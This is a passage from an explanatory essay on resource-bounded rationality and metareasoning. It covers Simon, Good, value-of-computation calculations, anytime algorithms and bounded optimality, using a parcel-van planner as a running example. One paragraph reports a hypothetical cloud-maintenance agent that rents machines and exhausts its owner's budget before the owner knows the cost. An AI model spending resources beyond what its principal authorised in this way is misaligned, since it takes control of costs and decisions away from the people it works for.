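# Resource-bounded agents and the costs of thinking and acting, for themselves and for others

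## What it costs an agent to think and to act

A resource-bounded agent has limited time, computing power, memory, energy or money to spend on deciding. Every person is resource-bounded, and so is every computer program that chooses actions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* points out that anyone with a body has senses of limited resolution, a top speed of thought and an imperfect memory. Economists and psychologists took up the subject in the 1950s, and by the late 1980s AI researchers were holding symposia on it. They wanted to know how an agent should choose when choosing itself uses up resources. The question is broader when the agent shares resources with other people, because its thinking and acting also use up road space, server capacity, electricity and clean air that they want.

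### Agents, utility and the perfect chooser

In AI, an agent is anything we can usefully describe by what it perceives and what it does. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) describes an agent as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. At each tick of a clock, the environment moves to a new state that depends on its old state and the agent's action. This continues while the agent is still working out what to do, and its action at those ticks is a "null action".

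The example from here on is a program that plans van rounds for a parcel firm. It perceives orders and traffic reports, and it acts by sending instructions to drivers.

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. In *Resource Rationality*, the philosopher Thomas Icard (2023) lists some of the places it can come from. An engineer may stipulate it, a biologist may equate it with reproductive fitness, an economist may infer it from an agent's choices, and a moral philosopher may want it to measure how good things are in absolute terms. For the parcel firm it is probably money. A stranger's lost half-hour enters the calculation only if whoever defined the utility included it.

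Outcomes are uncertain, so the agent needs an average. The expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over the possible states *s* of the world, of the probability of *s* times the utility of doing *a* in *s*:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*s*, *a*)

Suppose the main road takes 20 minutes when clear and 50 when jammed, and the chance of a jam is one in five. The expected time is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50 = 26 minutes. The back road always takes 30. If each minute matters equally, the van should take the main road. The orthodox rule for choice under uncertainty is to prefer the option with the highest expected value, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*.

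A perfectly rational agent follows that rule at every instant, given what it has perceived so far. It doesn't need to know everything, so a planner whose van happens to meet the one-in-five jam has made no mistake. But it must have the right answer as soon as the question comes up, and no real machine does. Russell and Subramanian explain that selecting an action takes computation and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents do not exist outside trivial environments.

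A van with fifteen stops can visit them in about 1.3 trillion orders. A program that checked a million orders a second would take fifteen days to try them all. Better methods are far faster for a round of this size, but they still take time, and other problems are much larger. Herbert Simon estimated that sixteen moves from the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations.

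A weaker requirement is that the agent eventually return what would have been the best choice when it started thinking. Russell and Subramanian call this calculative rationality and see little value in it. A chess program that has it will find the right move, but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. The parcel firm would receive at noon the plan that would have been best at eight o'clock.

None of this quite refutes the ideal of perfect rationality. If a winning strategy exists in chess, there is a sense in which the player ought to play it, and Icard grants that the difficulty of finding it does not obviously change that. Perfect rationality can still be a standard for judging decisions, but it is a poor guide for the planner, because the planner has to decide whether to keep calculating and a perfectly rational agent never faces that question.

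### Simon's limits and Good's deliberation costs

The modern discussion starts with Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon criticized the "economic man" of economic theory, who has a stable ranking of everything he might want, ample knowledge of his surroundings and the skill to compute his best option. He proposed replacing economic man with an organism whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity it actually has.

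Simon's most important step was to count the chooser's own limits as constraints. Economists usually treated the environment as given and the chooser as free, but Simon argued that part of the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism. An animal's top speed limits what it can do just as a fence does, and so does a limit on its computing. A theory of rational choice should therefore include the chooser's own limits among the facts of the problem. In that paper he wrote of "limited" rationality; the phrase "bounded rationality" seems to have reached print two years later, in his book *Models of Man*.

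The term "bounded rationality" has since come to cover a wide range of accounts that drop some assumption of perfect rationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* notes. Icard distinguishes two projects under the label. Some researchers keep the perfect chooser as the standard and catalogue how people fall short of it. Others want a new standard, which anyone who has to build a machine needs. It takes an agent's limits into account from the start and defines what doing well would mean for that agent.

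In 1971 the British statistician I. J. Good stated such a standard compactly. He called the classical ideal "type I" rationality and distinguished it from "type II" rationality, which Russell and Subramanian quote as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Deliberation costs include the time, computation, energy and money the agent uses to decide. A type II planner maximises the expected utility left after subtracting these costs. If ten more minutes of search shorten the delivery round by eight minutes, but the loaded vans wait in the yard meanwhile, the search was a mistake because the round finishes two minutes later.

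Simon's view, framed in terms of limits, is close to Good's, framed in terms of maximising, and they disagree mainly about what an agent can be expected to know. Simon allowed that if the pay-off and the cost of discovering alternatives came in the same units, one could rank options by a weighted sum of the two and speak of an optimal degree of persistence. But he objected that the organism does not in general know these costs and has no set of weights for combining them. He therefore proposed that it look for a satisfactory option and stop once it finds one, a procedure now known as satisficing.

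Good's definition has its own difficulty. Russell and Subramanian read it as requiring the agent to maximise over every possible pairing of a stretch of deliberation with an action, for a single decision. But picking the best stretch of deliberation is itself a computation, and it may well take more work than solving the original problem. They acknowledge that Good may have meant something looser. Some philosophers have concluded from this regress that a limited agent should give up on optimising. Icard replies that the standard is for someone assessing the agent from outside. The agent need not calculate it, or even try to meet it, and sometimes the assessor will judge that the agent should not have deliberated at all. That reply seems right, but the designer still has to find a procedure the agent can run.

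### Four kinds of cost

The parcel firm's planner incurs an intervention cost as well as a deliberation cost. Intervention cost is what an action itself uses up or disturbs, apart from the cost of deciding on it. Two more kinds of cost have their own rows, because a model that covers deciding and acting can still miss them.

| Kind of cost | On a delivery morning | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own computing | Twelve minutes of rented server time, with the vans waiting | The firm |
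| The action's effect on the world | A van churns up a grass verge and leaves a farm gate open | The owner of the verge and the farmer |
| Costs to other users | Forty vans fill a village street; the route search holds up other customers' jobs on the server | Other drivers, residents, the server's other customers |
| Energy and materials | Electricity, diesel, tyres, wear on chips and engines | The firm pays for them; the exhaust goes to everybody |

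The rows overlap. An action uses up diesel, so diesel is also an intervention cost, and the server's electricity is also a deliberation cost. Each row is included because it covers something the others can miss. If the firm ran its server on free sunlight, the other customers' jobs would wait just as long. The firm could also plan a route in a thousandth of a second and still block the village.

The right-hand column matters most for what follows. The firm sees its server and fuel bills but not the queue in the village, and the planner will ignore the queue unless somebody adds it to the planner's objective. Economists call this an external cost. Thinking can produce one as easily as driving can, which is easy to forget when a model includes deliberation only as a deduction from the thinker's own score.

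The usual definition of the cost of thinking makes costs to others even easier to forget. Icard analyses the cost of thinking as opportunity cost, the value of what the agent would otherwise have done with the resource. For the parcel firm, a minute of server time costs whatever the firm would have gained from its next-best use of that minute. This leaves out the delay to another customer's waiting job. The utility function can include that delay, but someone has to add it deliberately.

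The question has become a practical one for AI systems that act by themselves. Foster's *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes such an agent as constantly deciding how much computation, information, money and human attention to use, and how much risk to take, in making its decisions. In one of his examples, an agent that looks after a cloud service notices an anomaly and starts renting machines and running diagnostic tools, and its owner learns the cost only after the budget is gone.

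### A price or a cap

There are two standard ways to write a limit into a model. One is to charge for the resource. If *U* is how well a program π does at its task and *C* is what running it costs, then its overall value in Icard's notation is

*V*(π) = *U*(π) − *C*(π)

One can be subtracted from the other only if both are in the same units. In practice the modeller measures a convenient quantity, such as seconds or units of energy, and multiplies it by a fixed rate. Icard calls this an idealisation. It is reasonable for modest amounts, but it would fail for the parcel firm around the point where another minute of search makes the vans miss their delivery slots.

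The other way is to set a cap *b* and look for the program with the highest *U* among those that use no more than *b*. Simon's example is economic planning, where a mobilisation plan is feasible if it needs no more workers and no more steel than the country has. Using the resource carries no penalty up to the cap. Icard thinks this suits cases where the modeller can list every possible use of the resource, because the problem then already includes the competition between those uses. Time and energy go into nearly everything, so the modeller can't list all their uses and has to put a price on them instead.

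Suppose the first minute of route search saves a firm £8 of driving, the second £4, the third £2, the fourth £1 and the fifth 50p.

If each minute of search costs £1.50, the planner should search for three minutes, because the third minute is worth more than £1.50 and the fourth is worth less. If search is free but capped at three minutes, the planner should also search for three. Loosening that cap by one minute would gain the firm £1. This gain is the cap's shadow price, the amount by which the objective would improve if a binding limit were loosened by one unit. A two-minute cap would have a shadow price of £2, and a cap that the planner never reaches has a shadow price of zero.

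In this example, any price per minute between £1 and £2 has the same effect as the three-minute cap. This depends on each minute being worth less than the one before. Suppose instead that the first minute saves £2, the second nothing and the third £10. A one-minute cap gives one minute of search, but no price does, because whenever the first minute is worth buying, it is better to buy all three.

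When conditions change, an agent facing a fixed price adjusts how much it uses, while a cap holds the quantity steady and lets the shadow price change. If every saving doubles before Christmas, the planner searches for four minutes at £1.50 a minute. Under the cap, it still searches for three, and the shadow price rises to £2. Foster wants agents to have a budget in money, time, computation or risk that is more flexible than the caps operating systems impose on ordinary programs. The agent would reason about this budget as it works, spending more on a valuable goal and simplifying its approach as the budget runs low.

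When many firms share a server, a cap on each agent's time does not cap the total unless something also limits the number of agents. At three minutes per firm, ten firms use thirty minutes and a hundred use three hundred. The £1 shadow price measures only what another minute is worth to the parcel firm, and not what the next customer in the queue loses when the firm takes that minute.

The main proposals for handling all this are to price each computation, to choose the best program for the machine, to stop at good enough, to charge the agent for changing the world, and to set the cost from outside the agent. They part on four questions:

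- Can an agent judge what a piece of its own thinking is worth, cheaply enough for the judging to pay for itself?
- Do agents that reason better take better care of a resource they share?
- When each task comes to need less computing or energy, does total consumption fall, or does cheaper use lead to more use?
- Can a single number stand for all the costs, or do some of them need limits of their own?

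## Weighing each computation against its price

An agent can weigh a computation by treating it as an action. The parcel firm's planner can dispatch a van or search for another minute, and it should choose between them by expected utility, just as it chooses between roads. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the idea to 1968, when J. E. Matheson published it in a paper on the economic value of analysis and Good independently proposed it for chess programs. In the late 1980s, Eric Horvitz at Stanford, and Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald at Berkeley, built it into working programs. Researchers call the subject metareasoning, which means deciding which computations to run and when to stop and act.

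### What a computation is worth

A calculation changes only the planner's estimates of its options, not the roads or the parcels, so it is worth running only if it might change which option the planner chooses.

Suppose the planner has two plans for the afternoon. Plan A is worth £10 to the firm. The planner has only sketched plan B, and plans of that sort turn out to be worth £8 with probability 0.75 and £14 with probability 0.25. Plan B's expected value is therefore 0.75 × £8 + 0.25 × £14 = £9.50. If the planner has to act now, it should take plan A.

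If the agent first works out plan B in full, three times in four it finds that B is worth £8 and stays with plan A, which is worth £10. One time in four it finds that B is worth £14 and switches. Its expected result is 0.75 × £10 + 0.25 × £14 = £11. The calculation raises the expected result by £1, so it is worth doing only if it costs less than £1.

Write μᵢ for the expected value of option *i*, given the results so far. If the agent will run one computation *c* and then act, the value of computation is

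VOC(*c*) = E[max μᵢ after *c*] − max μᵢ now − cost(*c*)

The first term is never smaller than the second, so a free calculation does no harm on average, though it may well not help. If plan A were worth £14 or more, no result for plan B could change the planner's choice. If plan A were worth £8 or less, the planner could take plan B without checking. The gain is largest, at about £1.13, when plan A is worth £9.50, plan B's average. So an agent should think hardest about options that look close in value, provided it is still unsure about at least one of them.

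The 0.25 measures the planner's uncertainty about how its own arithmetic will come out, since the orders and map it already has determine plan B's value. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman (1989), in *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources*, make this uncertainty explicit for programs that calculate a probability. They write φ for the answer the program would reach if it finished. Until then it has a distribution over φ, and if it must act at once it should act on the mean. To value another *t* seconds of thought, it also needs a distribution over what that mean will be *t* seconds from now. This second distribution has to come from past runs of the algorithm, or from a proof about how fast the algorithm converges, because the program can't get it from the problem it is solving.

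### Algorithms that can stop at any time

Deciding when to stop is useful only if stopping early leaves the agent with a usable answer. Horvitz (1987), in *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, complained that computer scientists studied almost exclusively how long an algorithm takes to finish, as though an unfinished answer had no value. An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and improves it as it runs; the usual citation is a 1988 paper by Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy. For example, an anytime route search starts with any valid order of stops and swaps stops whenever doing so shortens the route. The dispatcher can interrupt it whenever the vans have to leave.

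Horvitz and Jack Breese, in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, list what they want from such algorithms. Any amount of computing should produce a result, and more computing should produce a better one. A small cut in the time available should make the result only a little worse. With enough time, the result should converge on the ideal one.

With an algorithm like that, the agent can go on computing while the expected improvement exceeds the loss from taking more time. In Horvitz's version, delay reduces the value of the answer, so he multiplies that value by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. In an invented example, a thorough method gives an answer worth 50 after one minute, 75 after two, 88 after three and 94 after four, while a crude method gives 60, 66, 68 and 69 at the same times. The table shows what is left of these values when each minute of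 delay removes 10% of the remaining value, and when it removes 40%.

| Minutes of computing | Thorough, 10% lost | Crude, 10% lost | Thorough, 40% lost | Crude, 40% lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | **54** | 30 | **36** |
| 2 | 61 | 53 | 27 | 24 |
| 3 | **64** | 50 | 19 | 15 |
| 4 | 62 | 45 | 12 | 9 |

At 10% the agent should run the thorough method for three minutes, even though a fourth minute would still improve the answer. At 40% it should run the crude method for one minute. Horvitz drew curves that show the same reversal for a patient in intensive care. His thorough method repeatedly drew random samples from a medical model, and his crude method left the less important links out of the model. When the patient suddenly shows signs of dangerously low oxygen, the program should switch to the crude method. In an extreme emergency, a stored default rule may do better than either method.

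Horvitz and colleagues then tested the approach on the case of a 75-year-old woman who suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing, she needs a ventilator quickly or she may have a cardiac arrest. If she is only in mild distress, the ventilator exposes her to a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator only if the probability of respiratory failure is above a threshold set by the utilities of these outcomes.

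The program calculated probabilities in a network of 37 linked medical facts, using an algorithm that keeps an upper and a lower bound on the answer and gradually tightens them. In a typical run, the gap between the bounds halved about every 36 seconds on a computer of the time. One way of dividing the whole problem gave 144 subproblems, which would take nearly half an hour at twelve seconds each.

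Suppose that after 72 seconds the bounds are 0.40 and 0.65, and the threshold for using the ventilator is 0.30. Every answer the program could still reach is above the threshold, so the remaining 27 minutes of computation wouldn't help a patient who can't breathe. Horvitz and colleagues found that in their sample cases the estimate could cross the threshold well before the calculation finished. They called the evidence preliminary, and it comes mostly from one network.

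### The trouble with looking one step ahead

Horvitz and colleagues propose that the agent stop when no further amount of computing, short or long, has a positive expected value. A rule that takes less computation checks only the next step and stops as soon as that step isn't expected to be worth the resources it uses. The two rules stop at the same point when each minute of thought is worth less than the one before, but they can stop at very different points when several steps are useful only in combination.

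For example, a planner might be choosing between two plans. Plan A pays £16. Plan B serves two villages, each equally likely to be worth nothing or £10, so it pays £10 on average. The planner can find out what either village is worth for 20p.

Suppose it checks one village. Plan B's expected value rises to £15 if the news is good and falls to £5 if it is bad, but plan A is better in both cases. Since no single check can change the choice, a planner that looks one step ahead values the check at minus 20p and dispatches plan A. But one time in four, both villages are worth £10, which makes plan B worth £20, or £4 more than plan A. Knowing about both villages is therefore worth £1 on average.

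| What the planner does | Expected pay-off of the chosen plan | Expected cost of checking | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | £16.00 | 0 | £16.00 |
| Checks one village, then acts | £16.00 | 20p | £15.80 |
| Always checks both | £17.00 | 40p | £16.60 |
| Checks the second only if the first is good | £17.00 | 30p | £16.70 |

The last policy gains 70p over acting at once. Its checks cost 30p on average because the planner needs the second one only half the time. A planner that only compares one check with two would also miss the best policy, because it should see the result of the first check before deciding whether to make the second.

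Russell and Wefald's 1991 definition allows for this. As Callaway and colleagues restate it in *Learning to Select Computations* (2017), the value of a computation is the expected improvement from running it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of the whole optimal sequence. By that definition, the first village check is worth 70p. But the agent must now consider every computation it might run later, which can be far more work than considering only the next one.

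That explains why people still use the one-step rule. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) developed a search method that assumes each step is the last, though they also showed that this assumption is "untenable in general". Their program for the board game Othello still soundly beat a program using alpha-beta search, the standard method, while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs judged positions with the same formula, so the advantage came from choosing which positions to examine. Evidently, choosing computations by an imperfect estimate of their worth can work better than using no estimate.

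Hay and colleagues later proved that the one-step rule can stop too early but never too late. Whenever it calls for another computation, the optimal policy does too.

### The metalevel decision problem

To say what the optimal policy is, Hay and colleagues wrote the whole business of deliberating as a Markov decision process. This is a standard model of decisions in sequence, in which each action brings a reward and moves the agent to a new state. In their version, the metalevel decision problem, a state is the list of results the agent has so far. In each state the agent can run another computation, which costs *c*, or it can stop. When it stops, it takes the option with the highest expected value and collects that value. If *N* is the number of computations it runs, a policy is worth

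E[max μᵢ on stopping − *c* · *N*]

The agent should use the policy that makes this as large as possible. An optimal agent's expected number of computations is therefore at most the value of knowing everything divided by the cost of one computation. In the village example, knowing everything is worth £1 and a check costs 20p, so the limit is five checks, though the best policy makes only 1.5 on average.

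Hay and colleagues show that an optimal agent may spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, with equal probability. Knowing which would raise the agent's chance of success by one twelfth on average. The agent can simulate the uncertain option, and each simulation ends in success or failure and subtracts a small fixed amount from the agent's payoff. Its estimate of the option depends only on how far successes outnumber failures. If they are level after twenty simulations, the agent has the same beliefs as when it started. If simulating was worthwhile then, it is worthwhile now, because the agent can't recover what it has already spent. The total subtracted may therefore exceed one twelfth, although long runs become exponentially less likely.

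In other cases, the number of simulations has a fixed upper limit. When an agent compares an option of known value between 0 and 1 with one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the optimal policy never runs more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, where c is the cost of each simulation. If c is 0.01, the limit is 22.

A designer also can't give each computation a fixed priority and have the agent always run the highest. In another of their examples, option 1 is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and option 2 is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances, and checking either option takes 0.2 off the agent's payoff. If those are the only options, option 2 is ahead, and only a check on option 1 can change the choice by itself. If there is also a third option known to be worth 1, the agent should check option 2 first, because that check gains 0.375 on average before the 0.2 is subtracted, while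 a check on option 1 gains 0.25. Checking option 2 is now useful because the agent can switch to the third option if option 2 turns out to be worth only 0.25.

Hay and colleagues had in mind the Go programs of the time, which chose moves by simulating thousands of random continuations. Many of these programs decided what to simulate next with a method called UCT, which comes from the study of bandit problems. In those problems, a gambler chooses among slot machines, and every pull costs or wins real money. But a program loses nothing extra by simulating a bad move instead of a good one. Hay and colleagues argue that bandit methods therefore neglect moves whose current estimates are low, and point out that these methods have no rule for stopping.

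Solving the metalevel problem exactly usually takes too much computation, so they tested approximations. Their "blinkered" policy can plan any number of computations ahead, but only about one option at a time. On random problems with 25 options, it did significantly better than every other policy they tried, even after subtracting the cost of its simulations, and this held over a wide range of costs. The one-step policy soon stopped improving as the cost per simulation fell, because it stopped simulating once no single simulation could change its choice.

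They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, and tested it on a 9 × 9 board. The new version used estimates of the value of information to choose which of its immediate moves to simulate, and used UCT further down the tree. It stopped simulating when the estimated value fell below a threshold and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against Pachi's UCT engine at the best threshold they found. The advantage was largest for medium budgets, because stopping early leads to bad moves when there are very few simulations, and the saved simulations add little when there are very many.

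Each setting was played 1,000 times, so 64% is well above what chance would explain. It is weaker evidence for metareasoning in general, because Pachi had stronger engines than the one they played against, and because the two sides had equal numbers of simulations rather than equal time. The comparison therefore leaves out whatever time the new version spent estimating the value of its simulations. The formalism also applies only to the choice at the top of the tree, as *A Stochastic Process Model of Classical Search* (2015) points out, and Hay and colleagues had nothing better than UCT for the positions below it.

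### Paying to decide how long to think

The time left out of the Go comparison brings back the regress problem in Good's definition. Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. In the village example, good metareasoning gains 70p, so a planner that spends £1 of server time finding the best checking policy would have done better to send out plan A immediately.

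Icard cites the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) for giving up on optimising. Economists, including John Conlisk and Barton Lipman, have taken up the same regress. Builders of metareasoning systems accept that it is real. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues, 2021) describes the metalevel decision as another problem with its own costs, to be solved with limited resources. Horvitz conceded in a 1987 footnote that designers would have to limit metalevel effort by experiment or rule of thumb.

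Their main reply is that somebody can compute the rules beforehand, so the agent only has to look them up while the vans are waiting. Einav and Fehling show how in *Computationally-Optimal Real-Resource Strategies for Independent, Uninterruptible Methods*, using the example of a space station with a leak of corrosive, explosive gas. The station's computer can simulate several ways of dealing with the leak, one after another, while the gas builds up. These simulations are not anytime algorithms, so interrupting one yields nothing.

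Einav and Fehling use dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end. Their small numerical example has two methods. Method 1 finds a remedy costing 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and method 2 with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If there is time for one more simulation and the best remedy so far costs 2, method 1 reduces the expected cost to 0.7 and method 2 only to 0.9. If the best so far costs 1, method 1 reduces it to 0.6 and method 2 to 0.5. The last row of the table therefore lists method 1 for the first case and method 2 for the second. Those figures are then used to find the best choice with two simulations left, and the process repeats back to the start. The small example limits the number of simulations but treats each one as free. The full version also includes the cost of each simulation and determines when the computer should stop.

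This shifts the computation that metareasoning requires but doesn't eliminate it. Einav and Fehling prove that their full problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly, although the problem is manageable when the numbers involved are small. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, prove similar hardness results for three basic settings that, they say, most real metareasoning systems would have to handle. Icard reports a parallel argument about living things, that evolution can't be relied on to have found the best strategy if finding it is intractable.

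The main reason to compute in advance is that the agent can use the result many times. If a table costs £70 of server time and gains the parcel firm 70p a decision, it pays for itself after a hundred decisions. The firm loses money on the table if the pattern of orders changes after fifty.

The table also doesn't have to be optimal. In *Learning to Select Computations*, Callaway and colleagues had a program learn a policy for choosing computations, using the fact that the value of the information lies between its one-step value and the value of knowing everything. In the village example those are zero and £1. They report that the learned policy came close to optimal on problems of when to stop, how to divide computation among options, and how to plan. It remained useful in a simulated emergency even after they counted the overhead of metareasoning, a test the Go experiment left out.

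This is probably a good enough answer for an engineer. A metareasoning rule only has to do better than acting without it, after counting the computation the rule itself uses, so it need not be the best possible rule. The regress is still a problem for an agent that is supposed to optimise everything, including its own optimising. Somebody has to decide how much effort goes into the rule, which is one reason Russell and Subramanian preferred bounded optimality, a standard that applies to the whole program, including its metareasoning.

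### Where the price comes from

All of these methods need a cost of computation as an input. Hay and colleagues define a metalevel decision problem as a model of what computations might reveal, together with a cost *c*. Einav and Fehling include the costs of deliberation in the problem statement. In Horvitz's intensive-care example, an expert physician had specified in advance how quickly delay reduces the value of an answer. Recent work on language models takes a similar approach. For example, *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a training method that imposes a cost on reasoning in proportion to the number of tokens.

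A designer who doesn't know the cost of a computation can sometimes estimate it. Hay and colleagues tried a range of thresholds in Go and kept the one that won most often. This made sense because the program could use a simulation saved on one move for the next, so its win rate reflected what it gave up by running each simulation. Icard notes that researchers who model human thinking often fit the exchange rate between effort and reward to their data.

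This kind of calibration can only detect downsides that affect the score. If Pachi had slowed down every other program on its server, its winning rate would have been the same. The physician's figure has a similar gap, because it counts the harm of delay to the woman who is struggling to breathe but not to a patient in the next bed who needs the same computer.

In the example of plans A and B, finishing the calculation is worth £1. Suppose the firm pays 70p for the server time, and another customer loses 50p because a job has to wait. At a price of 70p, the planner should finish the calculation, which leaves the firm 30p better off. At a price of £1.20, which includes the other customer's loss, it should send plan A straight away, because calculating would leave the firm and the customer 20p worse off between them. The formula gives the correct decision for whichever price the firm enters,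 but it doesn't determine which price the firm should enter.

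## Choosing the best program for the machine

The designer of the parcel firm's planner writes a program, which then carries out every step of the route search and gives the drivers every instruction. Russell and Subramanian conclude that a standard of rationality should apply to programs. A standard for single actions or computations may require something that no program on the machine can deliver, as perfect rationality does. If the standard is the best program the machine can run, some program always meets it.

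Moral philosophers made a similar shift, from asking which act has the best consequences to asking which general rule does, for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of computing.

### What makes a program the best

Take a machine *M* and the set of all programs it can run. Put one of them, *l*, to work in an environment *E*, and the result is a history of everything that happens there, including whatever happens while the program is still computing. The designer's utility function gives that history a score, *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*). If she doesn't know which environment the agent will meet, *V* is the average over the possible ones, weighted by their probabilities. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program in the set scores higher:

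*l*\* = argmax *V*(*l*, *M*, *E*), over all programs *l* that *M* can run

Perfect rationality maximises the same score, but over every conceivable way of responding to what the agent perceives, including those the machine could not produce in time. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would lose every game on time. The ordinary computer in the 1995 example had eight megabytes of memory, which can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. At least one of these programs gets the best expected results under tournament rules, though nobody knows which.

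This definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, since a slow program produces a worse history. It also avoids the regress, because any rule for when to stop thinking is part of the program.

The program has to handle a range of cases. In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) imagine an agent that is asked whether a number is prime. A right answer pays $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing pays $1. If the only number the agent will ever get is 7,919, the best program prints "prime" and stops. That program does no arithmetic, because whoever chose it already had to work out that 7,919 is prime. If the number could be anything below 2⁴⁰, the best program might instead run a quick test and pass if the result is inconclusive.

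### The mail sorter

Russell and Subramanian worked the idea out for a machine that reads the postal code on each letter and drops the letter into a bin. The machine has several neural networks for reading codes, and the slower ones are more accurate. A program is a sequence of networks. When the next letter arrives, the machine sorts the current one using the output of the most accurate network that has finished, or rejects it if none has.

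Suppose a quick network takes one second and is right 60% of the time, and a thorough one takes four seconds and is right 95% of the time. If the next letter always comes after three seconds, the machine should run only the quick network, and if it always comes after four and a half, only the thorough one. The best program is also a single network if there is no deadline but each second reduces the value of the answer by a fixed amount. As with Horvitz's two methods, the thorough network is better when that amount is small, and the quick one when it is large.

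Now suppose the next letter is equally likely to come at any moment in the next ten seconds.

| Program | Chance that only the quick network has finished | Chance that the thorough network has finished | Letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick only | 90% | none | 54% |
| Thorough only | none | 60% | 57% |
| Quick, then thorough | 40% | 50% | 71.5% |

The combined program is by far the best. It delays the thorough network by a second, but it has the quick network's answer ready if a letter arrives early.

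Russell and Subramanian prove that at least one of the best sequences runs its networks in increasing order of accuracy. That still leaves about a trillion candidates for 40 networks, but dynamic programming finds the best one without trying them all. Russell and Subramanian simulated 40 networks with running times from 1 to 40, whose accuracy rose steeply with running time at first and then levelled off. The best sequence and the best single network both did useful work fastest when letters came every ten seconds on average, and at that rate the sequence did about 7% better. The sequence's performance hardly changed when the letters came less regularly. The rule of thumb of using the network that would finish in time for half the letters did far worse than the best single network once the average gap was more than five seconds.

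A 7% gain with no extra hardware is worth having, but it comes from a simulation in which the designer knows every network's accuracy and running time and the pattern of arrivals. The proof covers only programs that run the given networks in a fixed order, so a quite different kind of program may do better on the same chip.

### Allowing for a faster machine

Strict bounded optimality depends on small details of the machine. If one instruction becomes slightly faster, a different program may become optimal. Computer scientists handled the same problem with ordinary algorithms by ignoring constant factors. They care whether the time to sort *n* items grows like *n* log *n* or like *n*², not whether one version takes twice as long as another.

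Russell and Subramanian define asymptotic bounded optimality in the same spirit. Let *V*\*(*l*, *M*, *n*) be the lowest score that program *l* gets on machine *M* in any environment of complexity *n*. The program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if there are fixed numbers *k* and *n*₀ such that, for every rival program *l*′ and every *n* above *n*₀,

*V*\*(*l*, *kM*, *n*) ≥ *V*\*(*l*′, *M*, *n*)

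where *kM* is the same machine running *k* times as fast. In other words, the program would match any rival in hard environments if it had a machine *k* times faster than the rival's. They speed up the machine, and don't just let the program run longer, because these programs decide for themselves how long to run and the environment doesn't wait for them.

This slack allows one program to cope with deadlines of every length. Suppose the designer has a good program for each known deadline, but the agent won't know its deadline. It can run the program built for a deadline of 1 second, then the one for 2 seconds, then 4, 8, 16 and so on, keeping the best result so far. On the original machine, these runs finish after 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 seconds. If the interruption comes just before the 31st second, the agent has only the 8-second result, while an agent that knew the deadline could have used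 nearly all 31 seconds on one run. The ratio is 31 to 8, just under four, and it approaches four as the runs get longer.

On a machine four times as fast, the delay disappears:

| Run built for a deadline of | Finishes, original machine | Finishes, machine four times as fast | Next run finishes, faster machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 s | 0.25 s | 0.75 s |
| 2 seconds | 3 s | 0.75 s | 1.75 s |
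| 4 seconds | 7 s | 1.75 s | 3.75 s |
| 8 seconds | 15 s | 3.75 s | 7.75 s |

The agent needs the 8-second result only until 7.75 seconds, when the next run finishes. So whenever the interruption comes, the agent already has a result from a program built for a deadline no earlier than the interruption. If the separate programs need a machine up to three times faster to match competing programs, the combined program may need one twelve times faster, because the factors of three and four multiply.

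In Russell and Subramanian's simulation, a mail sorter built this way had higher throughput and accuracy than the purpose-built programs at every arrival rate, but it ran on a machine four times as fast. If no deadline arrives and each second of delay reduces the value of the result, the designer still has to specify the level of quality at which the sorter should stop computing and act.

The factor of four doesn't matter in the theory, but it does raise the electricity bill. If the parcel firm's route searches use £5,000 of electricity a year, four times as many operations at the same energy per operation would cost £20,000. Much of that computation is also wasted. An agent interrupted just before the 16-second run finishes has done almost 31 seconds' worth of work on the original machine, and only 8 of those seconds went into the answer it uses. Russell and Subramanian would accept any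 constant that isn't enormous, which is sensible for a theory of how to design programs, but even a small constant can matter to whoever has to supply the power.

The strict definition can ignore energy use too. With a known deadline, the sorter's score doesn't depend on when it acts, as long as it acts in time. So a network that runs for the whole period scores higher than one that finishes in a tenth of it, even if the slower network sorts only one more letter in a million correctly. To prevent that, the designer has to include electricity use in the utility function.

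### When the other players are programs

A rival, unlike the letters, might respond to the sorter's choice of program. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) study games in which each player chooses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and the machine determines the player's move. Every machine has a complexity on each input, such as its running time or memory use. A player's payoff depends on the moves and can depend on every player's complexity, so the model can represent the harm that one player's computing does to another if the modeler writes that harm into the payoffs.

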